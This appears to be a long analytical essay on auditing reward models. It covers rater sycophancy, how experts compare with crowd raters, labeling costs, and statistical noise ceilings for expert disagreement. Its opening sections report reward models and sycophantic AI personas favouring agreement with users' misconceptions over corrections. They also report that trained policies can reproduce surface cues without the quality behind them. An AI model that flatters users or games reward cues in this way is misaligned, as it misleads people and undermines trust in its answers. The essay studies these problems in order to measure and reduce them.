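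They then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. One reply convincingly agreed with the user, another briefly corrected the misconception, and a third corrected it and explained why it was wrong. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred the agreeing reply to the brief correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred the explained correction to the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the agreeing reply 45% of the time. This was a stress test, because the researchers had generated 4,096 agreeing replies to each prompt and kept the one that a similar reward model scored highest.

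Crowd workers also compared the falsehoods with the explained corrections. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those that Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true. The workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so flattery probably had little to do with their mistakes. They were choosing between two persuasive arguments and had no internet access to check either one.

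More recent work has weakened the idea that raters simply like agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers from three datasets on how much they agreed with the user, and recorded whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user in 35.5% of pairs and the one that agreed less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries.

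Much of the agreement that people rewarded was deserved. In HH-RLHF, annotators favored agreement by 14.5 points when users made valid factual claims, and by 3.4 points when they made invalid claims about morals or relationships. Chatbot Arena voters favored agreement with those invalid claims by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against it. Arena voters may favor agreement more because they are often judging replies to their own opinions. The comparison between valid and invalid claims is rough because the two groups also differ in subject. A language model did the grading, although it matched human labels about 92% of the time.

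Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on many valid claims, where agreement is deserved, may learn to reward agreement in general, including with users who are wrong.

People tend to like agreeable assistants in experiments that directly vary the assistant's behavior. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic AI's answers 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic AI's, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than people who chose another AI to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave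 the most useful advice, so many of them seem to have cared more about companionship than about being corrected.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed one model to adopt four personas. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed wrong answers, the persona told to put accuracy first finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic persona. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the personas. They rated the accurate persona 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic one. They also trusted the accurate persona less than the model without special instructions.

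Those conversations were about opinions, so participants didn't have to choose between a right and a wrong answer. The instructions also changed tone and agreement together, so participants may have disliked the bluntness more than the disagreement. Neither sycophantic persona earned significantly higher ratings than the unmodified model.

### Explanations, length and tone

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest experiment on what makes a wrong answer convincing, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with an AI's answers, some of which were wrong. They varied whether each answer came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources, then recorded how often people submitted the same answer as the AI.

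| What the AI provided | Agreement when it was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People who saw only the answer agreed with the AI more often when it was wrong, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. When the explanation had no sources, people rated the justification at about 5.5 out of 7 whether the answer was right or wrong.

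For a reward model, the gap in agreement between right and wrong answers is what matters. Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by less than five, so they reduced the wrong answer's lead. The danger arises when only the wrong answer is explained, since people agreed with 82.8% of wrong answers that had an explanation and 67.2% of right answers that had none. Kim and colleagues showed people one answer at a time, so we can only guess from these figures how they would choose between two. The pattern does fit the result from Sharma and colleagues, whose reward model rejected corrections without explanations but usually accepted those with them.

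Sources worked better, putting the right answer ahead by about five points, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. People could also catch some errors without help. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but its figures, 213 million out of 430 million, come to about half. People still agreed with the three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The researchers did not add the contradictions deliberately, so the questions may account for some of the difference.

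An explanation makes an answer longer as well as more complete, and Kim and colleagues did not separate the two. None of the other studies varied length alone either, but their comparisons suggest that people don't need an answer to be longer to prefer it. People preferred ChatGPT's legal advice to the lawyers', although ChatGPT's averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170. Zhou and colleagues matched their articles for length, and GPT-3's medical answers were about as long as the doctors'. The AI answers were much longer only in the mental health study, so length may have contributed to their appeal there.

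There is little evidence that a confident tone wins readers over. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's decisive language may have done so, but they did not test this. In the mental health study, the preferred AI answers contained more hedging words than the therapists' answers, although longer answers have more room for them. The AI fact-checks expressed less certainty than the professionals' and still won most comparisons. When Zhou and colleagues looked at individual pairs, the difference in certainty did not predict which article readers preferred. These are all correlations, so confidence could still matter when everything else is equal.

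Good organization may matter more to readers than short words and sentences. Readers of the fact-checks said they liked AI articles that began with the main point and left out unnecessary detail, though their explanations for their choices may be incomplete. Standard readability formulas, which rely mostly on word and sentence length, rated the AI's legal advice, counseling and fact-checks as harder to read than the professionals' versions. Yet users found the AI's counseling clearer, and most readers said the same of its fact-checks.

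A reward model can learn any of these cues, even one that correlated with raters' choices without influencing them. A policy trained against that reward model may then produce the cue without the quality that usually comes with it.

### Mistakes and differences in taste

Kim and colleagues asked people for the correct answer, so anyone who agreed with a wrong answer was mistaken by their own standard. The crowd workers who preferred a persuasive falsehood to an explained correction were probably mistaken in the same way. These are errors of fact, and they are most likely when the false claim is plausible, the argument for it looks complete and the reader can't check it.

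People generally say they want the truth. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analyzed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the responses, while most other values each came up in fewer than a quarter. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims with sources, some expert opinion, and others wanted the AI to include unpopular views. A panel of doctors would share only some of these standards.

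One way to identify an error of fact is to give the reader the missing information and ask again. Someone who liked the friendly answer about warfarin and ibuprofen would presumably change their mind on learning about the risk of bleeding. They might still prefer its tone, and there would be nothing wrong with that. The preference for warmth and clarity in the mental health study looks like a similar matter of taste, and many therapists share it. The preference is also limited, since about three quarters of the users said they would rather get help from a human therapist, and only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend an AI even for general information.

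When patients prefer a medical answer that is easier to understand over one that is more complete, they may want something different from what physicians want, or they may be making a mistake. A patient who would rather not read an extra paragraph on rare causes that a physician wants included has a different preference. But if the paragraph says when to go to the hospital, preferring the shorter answer is a mistake that could be dangerous. For the legal advice, we can't tell which is the case until lawyers grade the answers.

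The crowd is therefore not always at fault when it disagrees with an expert panel. Experts can be swayed by presentation too, and the physicians who knew they were grading an AI may have been unfairly harsh. An auditor can hide the source of each answer, as in the warfarin audit, and ask both groups the same questions, with separate ratings for accuracy and clarity. If the groups disagree about accuracy, the auditor can show the lay raters the relevant evidence and see whether they change their minds.

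## Who counts as an expert, and what do their labels cost?

An expert's judgment should override the crowd's when a question has a correct answer independent of opinion and the expert's training helps to find it. A physician's judgment should therefore prevail on whether ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, but a physician has no special standing to decide on patients' behalf whether an answer sounds too brusque. Most medical answers raise both kinds of question, so an auditor has to separate them before hiring anyone.

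### Three roles for an annotator

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the people whose judgments train a model. In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, so the designers can overrule them freely. In the evidence role, annotators tell the designers something new about the facts or about what a community believes. In the authority role, annotators decide because they are a representative sample of the public, and designers who have accepted this arrangement have reason to follow the annotators' decisions even when they disagree.

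The labelers' role determines whom to hire and what to do with their labels. Labelers who serve as an extension of the designers should think like them. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A reward model trained on such labels could disagree with physicians because the researchers' instructions were medically wrong, even if the labelers followed them perfectly.

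To gather evidence about a fact, an auditor should ask people with relevant expertise a question that draws on it, such as "Given what you know, is this true?" Agreement among them suggests that they are tracking the same fact, and the auditor can usually accept the majority's verdict. If the audit concerns a community's preferences, the auditor should instead survey a representative sample and report how opinion divides, because the disagreement is part of what the survey measures.

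Coyne uses medication dosage as an example of a factual question that evidence should settle, but would leave an assistant's tone largely to the company that builds it, because no tone is objectively correct and the company has a right to decide how its product speaks. Where the right tone depends on culture, the community sets the standard. Neither argument makes physicians the final authority on tone. An auditor who wants to know whether patients find the warfarin answer cold should ask patients. Physicians may still know something relevant, such as whether a friendly tone leads patients to ignore a warning, but that is a question about how patients behave.

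Some questions mix facts and values. A physician can estimate how much a stronger painkiller raises the risk of bleeding, but how much risk to accept for pain relief is mostly the patient's decision. Physicians asked only "Which answer is better?" will combine their medical knowledge with their own tolerance for risk. Coyne calls a related problem fragmentation, in which vague instructions lead annotators to answer different questions. The auditor can avoid this by asking separately about factual errors, acceptable risk and tone, and letting the physicians override the crowd only on the facts.

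### Credentials, seniority and specialty

A credential is a rough sign that someone can answer the factual questions. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, checked credentials with unusual care. They had physicians compare the answers AI tools gave to questions that other physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool. Every judge was licensed and practicing in the United States. The researchers took each judge's specialty from the national provider registry and assigned only questions from that specialty.

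Other panels are less specialized. Three general practitioners with four to five years' experience labeled *Med-RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that judge medical answers involving images. For *MedPAIR* (2025), 36 physician trainees marked which details of an exam question mattered. Trainees suited this task because they know such exams well, but they would be a weaker standard for advice to real patients.

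Senior experts do not always agree with each other. In *MedSonor* (2026), six physicians judged the same 18 comparisons of answers from AI models that work with clinical audio. The two attending physicians, who had finished their training, agreed with each other 52.9% of the time, while the residents, who were still in training, agreed 59.8% of the time. With only 18 comparisons, the attendings' figure has a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points, so the study cannot show which group agreed more. Agreement is also weak evidence that the judgments were correct.

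There is little evidence on whether specialists judge differently from generalists. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), physicians who knew a case's specialty scored AI reasoning slightly lower on every dimension than those who did not, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A better reason to match physicians to cases in their specialty is that nearly all the AI models in the study outperformed non-specialists on the cases themselves. A physician outside their field may therefore know less than the model they are judging.

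The physicians in *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025) gave AI answers about internal medicine a median harm score of 2, compared with 1 in most specialties. Most of the reviewers were internists, and the researchers suggested they may have been stricter in the field they knew best. But neurology answers scored worse, at 3, and an earlier study had also found AI diagnoses less accurate in both fields, so the internal medicine answers may simply have been worse.

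Feng and colleagues found that physicians preferred OpenEvidence to three general-purpose models, but the general-purpose models did better in an earlier study with 12 physicians and no known matching by specialty. The earlier study also drew its questions from ChatGPT users and had reviewers score answers one at a time, so we can't tell whether the newer study's use of matched experts explains the difference. OpenEvidence ran the newer survey, although the outside researchers agreed on the design and analyzed the results without knowing which system was which.

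### Time, tools and borrowed judgments

A qualified expert still needs enough time to find an error. The physicians in that survey took a median of 127 seconds to compare two answers on five qualities. Someone reading 250 words a minute can read about 530 words in that time, with little or no time left to look anything up. All four AI systems won more accuracy comparisons than they lost when their answer was the longer one. Longer answers may have been better, but hurried experts may also have used length as a shortcut, much as lay readers use other cues. Feng and colleagues discarded ratings made in under ten seconds, which removes people who click at random but not those who skim.

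An auditor can set a longer time limit and let physicians use the references they would use at work, such as a database of drug interactions. The auditor needs a separate rule for language models, because if some panel members privately ask a chatbot which answer is better, the audit partly compares the reward model with another AI, and the two may make the same mistakes.

*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) lists behavioral signs that a participant is using a language model, including unusually even typing, frequent switching between windows and attempts to copy or paste. These signs work less well for expert panels, because choosing between two answers takes one click and leaves no typing to analyze, and a conscientious physician also switches windows to check a dose. The auditor can ask for a short written reason and put the permitted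 references on the rating page, which makes leaving the page more suspicious, but neither these measures nor the behavioral signs catch an expert who consults a chatbot on a phone.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, describes a writer who applied to Mercor, a company that hires professionals for AI data work. An AI interviewed the writer, and the job offer required a background check and software that monitors the whole computer.

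Another safeguard is to mix in golden questions, whose answers the auditor already knows. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that these questions should have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary items. In their experiments on Prolific, an online platform for research participants, such questions revealed annotators' behavior better than traditional attention checks did.

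The need for certainty follows from one of their models, in which a rater either judges an item carefully or guesses. Suppose careful experts always get the golden questions right. Someone who guesses on half of them will get 75% right, and has a 6% chance of getting ten in a row right. If careful experts split 60–40 on a question, the same person picks the majority answer 55% of the time, compared with 60% for a careful expert. The auditor would need about 600 such questions to have an 80% chance of catching that person while wrongly flagging 5% of careful experts.

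Golden questions catch guessing, but an expert who pastes in a chatbot's verdict will pass whenever the chatbot is right. The auditor could include pairs that physicians find easy but common LLM judges get wrong. An expert who repeatedly makes the same mistakes as the models should be reviewed but not automatically dismissed, since people and models can be wrong for the same reasons. The correct answers should come from settled references, such as a drug's official label, because removing physicians who disagree with the auditor's own opinions would make the panel reflect those opinions.

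Pay can also encourage care. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a theoretical model to compare a pass-or-fail bonus with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. As the employer checks more items, pay that rises with quality approaches the ideal result much faster than the bonus does.

### What experts charge

Advertised pay varies enormously, even within a profession. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks job listings on AI training platforms and calculates each platform's median hourly rate. On December 4, 2026, the lowest- and highest-paying platforms in three fields were:

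| Field | Lowest median | Highest median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |

Part of the gap exists because platforms hire in different countries, and the medical figures mix physicians with nurses. Individual listings can pay more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports offers of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $120 for software engineers. Mercor has advertised $100 to $200 for emergency physicians and $70 to $110 for software engineers. These rates are what the experts earn, and an auditor who hires through a platform will likely also pay the platform's fee.

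Published datasets give a better idea of total costs. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours producing 3,108 accepted rubrics. At $100 an hour, that comes to about $92,000, or about $30 per rubric, while a language model wrote rubrics for about two cents each. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of OpenAI's health benchmark HealthBench, paid physicians about 860,000 yen for 80 cases and planned an hour for each. That is about $72 an hour at 150 yen to the dollar. Lawyers' time is more expensive. *JudgmentBench* (2026) valued 242 hours of it at $48,500, or about $200 an hour.

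The time needed for each judgment depends on the task. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds (about seven minutes) to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. Marking the good and bad passages as well raised the total to only 455 seconds. The extra 36 seconds are probably worthwhile in an audit, because the marks show which sentence an expert objected to.

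### A budget for 500 pairs

If three physicians judge each of 500 pairs, they make 1,500 judgments. At seven minutes per judgment, the work takes 175 hours. At $150 an hour, the middle of Mercor's range for emergency physicians, it costs $26,250, or $52.50 per pair.

A reasonable rate for the crowd is $31 an hour, the average for freelance AI trainers in early 2026 according to Mercor's *Freelance AI Training Jobs Guide*. That average may include some experts, and cheaper raters are available. The master's students who checked answers for *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) earned 16 euros an hour. At $31 an hour, the same 1,500 judgments cost $5,425, about a fifth of the physicians' price.

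| Time per judgment | Total hours | Physicians | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 seconds | 53 | $7,900 | $1,600 |
| 7 minutes | 175 | $26,250 | $5,425 |
| 15 minutes | 375 | $56,250 | $11,625 |

The time allowed per label affects the budget about as much as the choice between physicians and crowd workers. *JHealthBench-L* planned fifteen minutes for each reviewer of a case. At that pace, crowd workers would cost more than physicians who spend two minutes per pair.

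These figures leave out recruitment and training. If the same three physicians judge every pair, each must work 58 hours, which few practicing doctors can spare. Spreading the work across 30 physicians reduces this to about six hours each, but an hour of paid training for everyone adds $4,500. Recruiting enough physicians may be harder than paying them. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the survey, each answering at most 18 questions. At that rate, an auditor would have to contact nearly 7,000 physicians to collect 1,500 judgments. Those who respond may also differ from other physicians.

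The auditor needs to screen the crowd workers too. According to PYMNTS, experts now make up 30% of Prolific's participants, so a supposedly lay sample could include physicians.

The auditor could hire 15 crowd raters per pair for roughly the price of three physicians. If each rater independently has a 75% chance of picking the better answer, a majority of the 15 will pick it 98% of the time, so physicians would add little. But if most raters mistake a fluent wrong answer for the better one, hiring more of them makes the majority more likely to choose it.

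## How high can a reward model score when the experts disagree?

When two physicians prefer different answers to the same question, a reward model can agree with only one of them, so no model can score 100% against experts who disagree. The highest score any model could get is the noise ceiling, and an auditor needs to estimate it before interpreting a result. An accuracy of 75% would be mediocre if the ceiling were 95%, but close to the best possible if it were 77%.

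The highest score a reward model can reach is usually above the rate at which experts agree with each other. Researchers often use that rate as the ceiling, which can make a mediocre reward model look as good as any model could be.

### From a split panel to a ceiling

Suppose that a share p of all qualified physicians would prefer answer A to answer B. If an auditor picks two of them at random, both prefer A with probability p² and both prefer B with probability (1 − p)². They agree with probability

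p² + (1 − p)²

A scalar reward model gives the two answers the same scores every time, so it always prefers the same one. It matches a random physician with probability p if it prefers A, and with probability 1 − p if it prefers B. The best it can do is prefer the more popular answer, which gives a ceiling of

max(p, 1 − p)

When 90% of physicians prefer response A, two physicians chosen at random agree 82% of the time, but the best possible model, which always picks A, matches a random physician 90% of the time. The model scores higher because it disagrees with a physician only when that physician prefers the other response, whereas two physicians disagree whenever exactly one of them does.

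If m is the share of physicians who prefer the more popular answer, the ceiling is higher than their agreement by (1 − m)(2m − 1). This gap is zero when the physicians are unanimous or evenly split, and widest, at 12.5 points, when three quarters prefer the same answer.

An audit averages over many pairs, some easier than others. Suppose experts split 90–10 on 60% of the pairs and 60–40 on the rest.

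| Split among experts | Share of pairs | Two experts agree | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 60% | 82% | 90% |
| 60–40 | 40% | 52% | 60% |
| Whole audit | 100% | 70% | 78% |

A reward model that scored 74% in this audit would agree with the experts more often than they agree with each other (70%), but would still be four points below the ceiling. An auditor who mistook 70% for the ceiling would conclude that the model had no room to improve.

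Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed the same thing by simulation. Two simulated annotators labeled examples according to a shared tendency plus some randomness, and a simple model learned from their labels. The annotators agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the model agreed with them at 0.67 because it had learned the tendency without the randomness. The model did worse than the annotators when it lacked information they relied on heavily. The researchers also cite 20 real systems that scored higher than their annotators' agreement with each other.

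### What the agreement rate can establish

In a real audit, the auditor doesn't know p. Two expert labels for each pair show only how often the two labels match, which is the agreement rate A. The auditor can use A to calculate a range that contains the ceiling.

For a single pair with agreement a, solving a = m² + (1 − m)² gives m = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. The square root flattens out as a rises, so an audit that mixes easy and hard pairs has a lower average ceiling than one with the same agreement on every pair. The ceiling for the whole audit lies between

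A and (1 + √(2A − 1))/2

If two experts agree on 70% of pairs, the highest accuracy a reward model can expect against one expert's labels is between 70% and 82%. The upper limit applies if the experts split about 82 to 18 on every pair. The lower limit applies if they are unanimous on 40% of the pairs and evenly split on the other 60%.

To narrow this range, the auditor needs at least four expert labels on some of the pairs. Collecting more pairs with two labels each would not help. If a fraction 1/2 + d of experts prefer the more popular answer in a pair, the ceiling for that pair is 1/2 + d, and two experts agree with probability 1/2 + 2d². The auditor can therefore estimate the average of d² from two labels per pair, but the ceiling depends on the average of d. A third label does not help either, because the chance that three experts are unanimous is 1/4 + 3d², which also depends only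 on d².

*TripScore* (2025) shows what researchers have to assume when they have fewer labels. In the study, 203 professional travel planners compared pairs of AI-written itineraries. Three planners judged each pair, and they could reject both itineraries. Any two planners agreed 71.7% of the time. From this, the researchers calculated a ceiling of 83.9%, assuming that every comparison was equally hard. As a check, they predicted that all three planners would agree on 59.4% of comparisons, and they agreed on 59.0%. But with three judges, how often all of them agree follows almost entirely from how often two of them agree, so this check would have come out well even if the assumption were false. If some comparisons were easy and others close to a coin toss, the true ceiling would be lower.

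Many studies report kappa instead of the raw agreement rate. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds the level expected by chance:

κ = (A − C)/(1 − C)

where C is the chance level. Cohen's kappa applies to two raters and Fleiss' kappa to any number. When the order of the answers is random, C is 50%, so κ = 2A − 1 and the ceiling lies between (1 + κ)/2 and (1 + √κ)/2. A kappa of 0.40 may sound too low for a useful audit, but it is equivalent to 70% agreement and allows a ceiling as high as 82%.

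### Majority votes and leave-one-out comparisons

Auditors usually score a reward model against the panel's majority vote, which is less noisy than one expert's choice and so raises the highest score a model can reach. In the audit with 70% agreement, the best possible model would match a single expert 78% of the time, the majority of three experts 84% of the time, and the majority of five 87% of the time. A larger panel would usually raise a mediocre model's score too, even though the model itself hadn't improved.

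The effect is visible in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), where four people and an LLM judge rated the same 168 images. The judge's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 against each person separately, but 0.73 against their majority. No two people had a kappa as high as 0.73, but that comparison is unfair because each person was compared only with other individuals, not with a majority vote. Comparing the judge with each person separately is fairer, and by that measure it was only slightly ahead of the average human pair, whose kappa was 0.53.

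Averaging ratings has the same effect as taking a majority vote. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), two people's ratings of a scientific figure were within one point of each other 71.5% of the time, while a model's rating was within one point of the human average 93.4% of the time. *SciFigQual-Bench* warns against reading this as superhuman performance.

An auditor can make a fair human comparison by scoring each expert against the rest of the panel, which is called a leave-one-out comparison. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used this method to test an automatic grader on 159 AI responses. Three senior physicians judged each response, and the researchers compared each physician with the other two and asked a fourth to decide where those two disagreed. The grader passed if it scored no lower than the bottom quartile of the physicians, or if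 its margin of error included their average.

When measuring how often an expert agrees with the majority, it is easy to count the expert's own vote by mistake, which makes the ceiling too high. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), five professional designers compared pairs of AI-generated designs. They voted 5–0 on 17% of the pairs, 4–1 on 36% and 3–2 on 47%. *TASTE* reports a leave-one-out ceiling of 74.1%, but its formula is the average share of votes that went to the winning design, which includes each designer's own vote. Designers who flipped coins would get about 69% by this formula. Comparing each designer with the majority of the other four, and counting ties as half, gives about 60%. The paper's model scored 61.1%, so it may have been about level with a typical designer instead of 13 points behind.

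Helping to produce adjudicated labels also raises an expert's score against them. Two physicians judged each response for *JHealthBench-L*, and a further review settled their disagreements. The physicians agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.76, but with the final labels at 0.86 and 0.90.

A similar circularity arises when an auditor estimates the ceiling from the same votes used to score the model. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this by splitting the raters into two groups, one for estimating the ceiling and the other for scoring. If a model still scores well above the ceiling, the researchers take this as a sign that the estimate is too low, the test labels have leaked, or the score and the ceiling come from different procedures.

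A leave-one-out score measures how well a typical expert does, and it is usually lower than the best possible score. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) therefore reports both. The distinction also matters for numerical ratings, such as marks out of ten or rubric totals. In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, Uto (2026) treats each mark as the essay's true score plus a random error by the rater. The reliability of the marks, ρ, is the share of their variance that comes from true scores. A model that predicted every true score exactly would have a correlation of √ρ with the marks.

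Uto simulated two raters who marked essays from 0 to 10 with fairly large errors. Their agreement with each other was 0.68 on weighted kappa, which penalizes larger differences more heavily. A model as error-prone as one rater would score about 0.75 against the raters' average mark, and a perfect model would score about 0.90.

### Testing a claimed upper bound of 71.4%

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, treat agreement between annotators as the limit on a reward model's accuracy. They had 16 people with at least a master's degree compare 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Three annotators judged each pair, and their majority vote became the label. Any two annotators agreed 71.4% of the time, which the researchers call "a practical upper bound" for any model trained on the labels. Their best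 model, which writes a rubric for each question and grades reports against it, scored 65.7% on the held-out pairs. They conclude that most of its remaining errors were on ambiguous pairs.

The agreement rate doesn't support this conclusion. With 71.4% agreement, the ceiling against a single expert could be as high as 83%. Against the majority of three, the best model would match the label on a given pair with probability 1/2 + 1.5d − 2d³, where d is the distance between 1/2 and the share of experts who prefer a given response. This probability could average as high as 92% across pairs. It would average as low as 71.4% only if experts were either unanimous or evenly split on every pair. The true ceiling is between these extremes, and it must be below 92% because agreement varied by topic, with a kappa of 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts.

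How well the model appears to do depends on the ceiling. Its accuracy is 73% of the way from chance (50%) to a ceiling of 71.4%, but only 37% of the way to a ceiling of 92%. It was wrong on about 34% of the pairs, and between 8 and 29 of those 34 percentage points could be unavoidable because the experts disagree with each other. By the same arithmetic, a new expert from the same pool would match the majority labels between 71% and 78% of the time, so the model probably does worse than a typical expert.

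### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, grades AI health advice against criteria written by physicians. OpenAI also had physicians judge whether particular responses met some of these criteria, to compare their verdicts with those of its automatic grader, GPT-4.1. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the grader had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. The physicians' scores against each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme, so GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

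This makes GPT-4.1 roughly comparable to a physician as a grader, but doesn't show that it had reached the ceiling. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, each of which is one response judged on one criterion. Since 94% of cases had exactly two judges, the agreement rate was about 77.5%, which puts the ceiling for raw accuracy between roughly 78% and 87%. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so a grader that always did so would be 77% accurate. Such a grader would not score well on macro F1, which can also reveal small differences. For example, on 52 cases that *JHealthBench-L* shares with HealthBench, automatic graders scored about 0.67, while physicians scored 0.73 against each other.

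Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians to find the sources of the disagreement. They first divided up the variance in the labels, each of which was either "met" or "not met".

| Source | Share of label variance |
|---|---|
| Which physician judged | 2.4% |
| Which criterion they applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The small share for physicians means that few of them were consistently strict or lenient. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so an auditor could not have fixed this panel by dismissing its outliers. The medical specialty of the question also made little difference, as no two of the 26 specialties had significantly different disagreement rates.

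Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to physicians responding differently to particular cases and to inconsistency within individual physicians. This overstates the disagreement, because their statistical model had no separate term for the case. The remainder therefore also includes differences that physicians agreed about, such as when one response plainly met a criterion and another plainly failed it. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, which accounts for only about 60% of the total variance. So roughly a fifth of the total probably comes from real differences between responses that both physicians recognized.

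Incomplete or ambiguous questions stood out as a cause of disagreement. In a separate group process, physicians had labeled some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked relevant information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. When the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, they disagreed on 13.4%, practically the same as with no uncertainty.

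Of all the groups of criteria, physicians disagreed least about those on hedging (19.2%) and most about those on seeking more context (30.0%). Physicians can agree that a response should admit uncertainty even when none of them knows the answer. Nobody added the missing information to the same questions to see whether disagreement fell, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. The uncertainty labels accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

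An auditor could still add details such as the patient's age and other medicines to the questions, which would probably raise the ceiling somewhat. But real patients often leave these details out, and a good answer may ask for them. To test this, the auditor can keep some incomplete questions and ask the experts specifically whether each answer requests the necessary information.

The HealthBench data can't show how much of the disagreement came from individual physicians being inconsistent, because no physician judged the same case twice. Inconsistency could account for a lot of it. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reexamined the same breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline abnormality, only 53% of the time.

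### Error or legitimate difference?

If experts disagree because they sometimes make mistakes, a larger panel will usually identify the better answer, but if they disagree because they have different values, it will only establish which view is more common. The formula for the ceiling is the same in both cases, so the auditor can't tell from the agreement rate alone which one applies.

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, studied disagreements about values. They used 50 clinical dilemmas with two medically reasonable options each, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. Two physicians had to approve each dilemma, and reviewers rejected more than half of the candidate dilemmas. Then 25 other physicians chose between the options. Their agreement was low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.244), and in 24 of the 50 cases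 neither option won more than 70% of the votes. The median case split them 18 to 7, so on such a case a model can match a randomly chosen physician at most about 72% of the time.

More training data would not help a reward model here, because many physicians in the minority have made no mistake. The researchers deliberately chose divisive cases, so this level of disagreement is not typical of medical advice. But the study shows a risk in treating the majority as correct. Most of the language models they tested gave the same recommendation nearly every time, even on cases that sharply divided the physicians. A policy trained to follow the majority could likewise give every patient the recommendation that 18 of 25 physicians would make.

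Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, argues more generally that researchers are wrong to treat all variation in labels as noise, because a question can have several plausible answers. Evidence from ordinary preference data largely supports this view. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined disagreements in two datasets and found that more than 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other.

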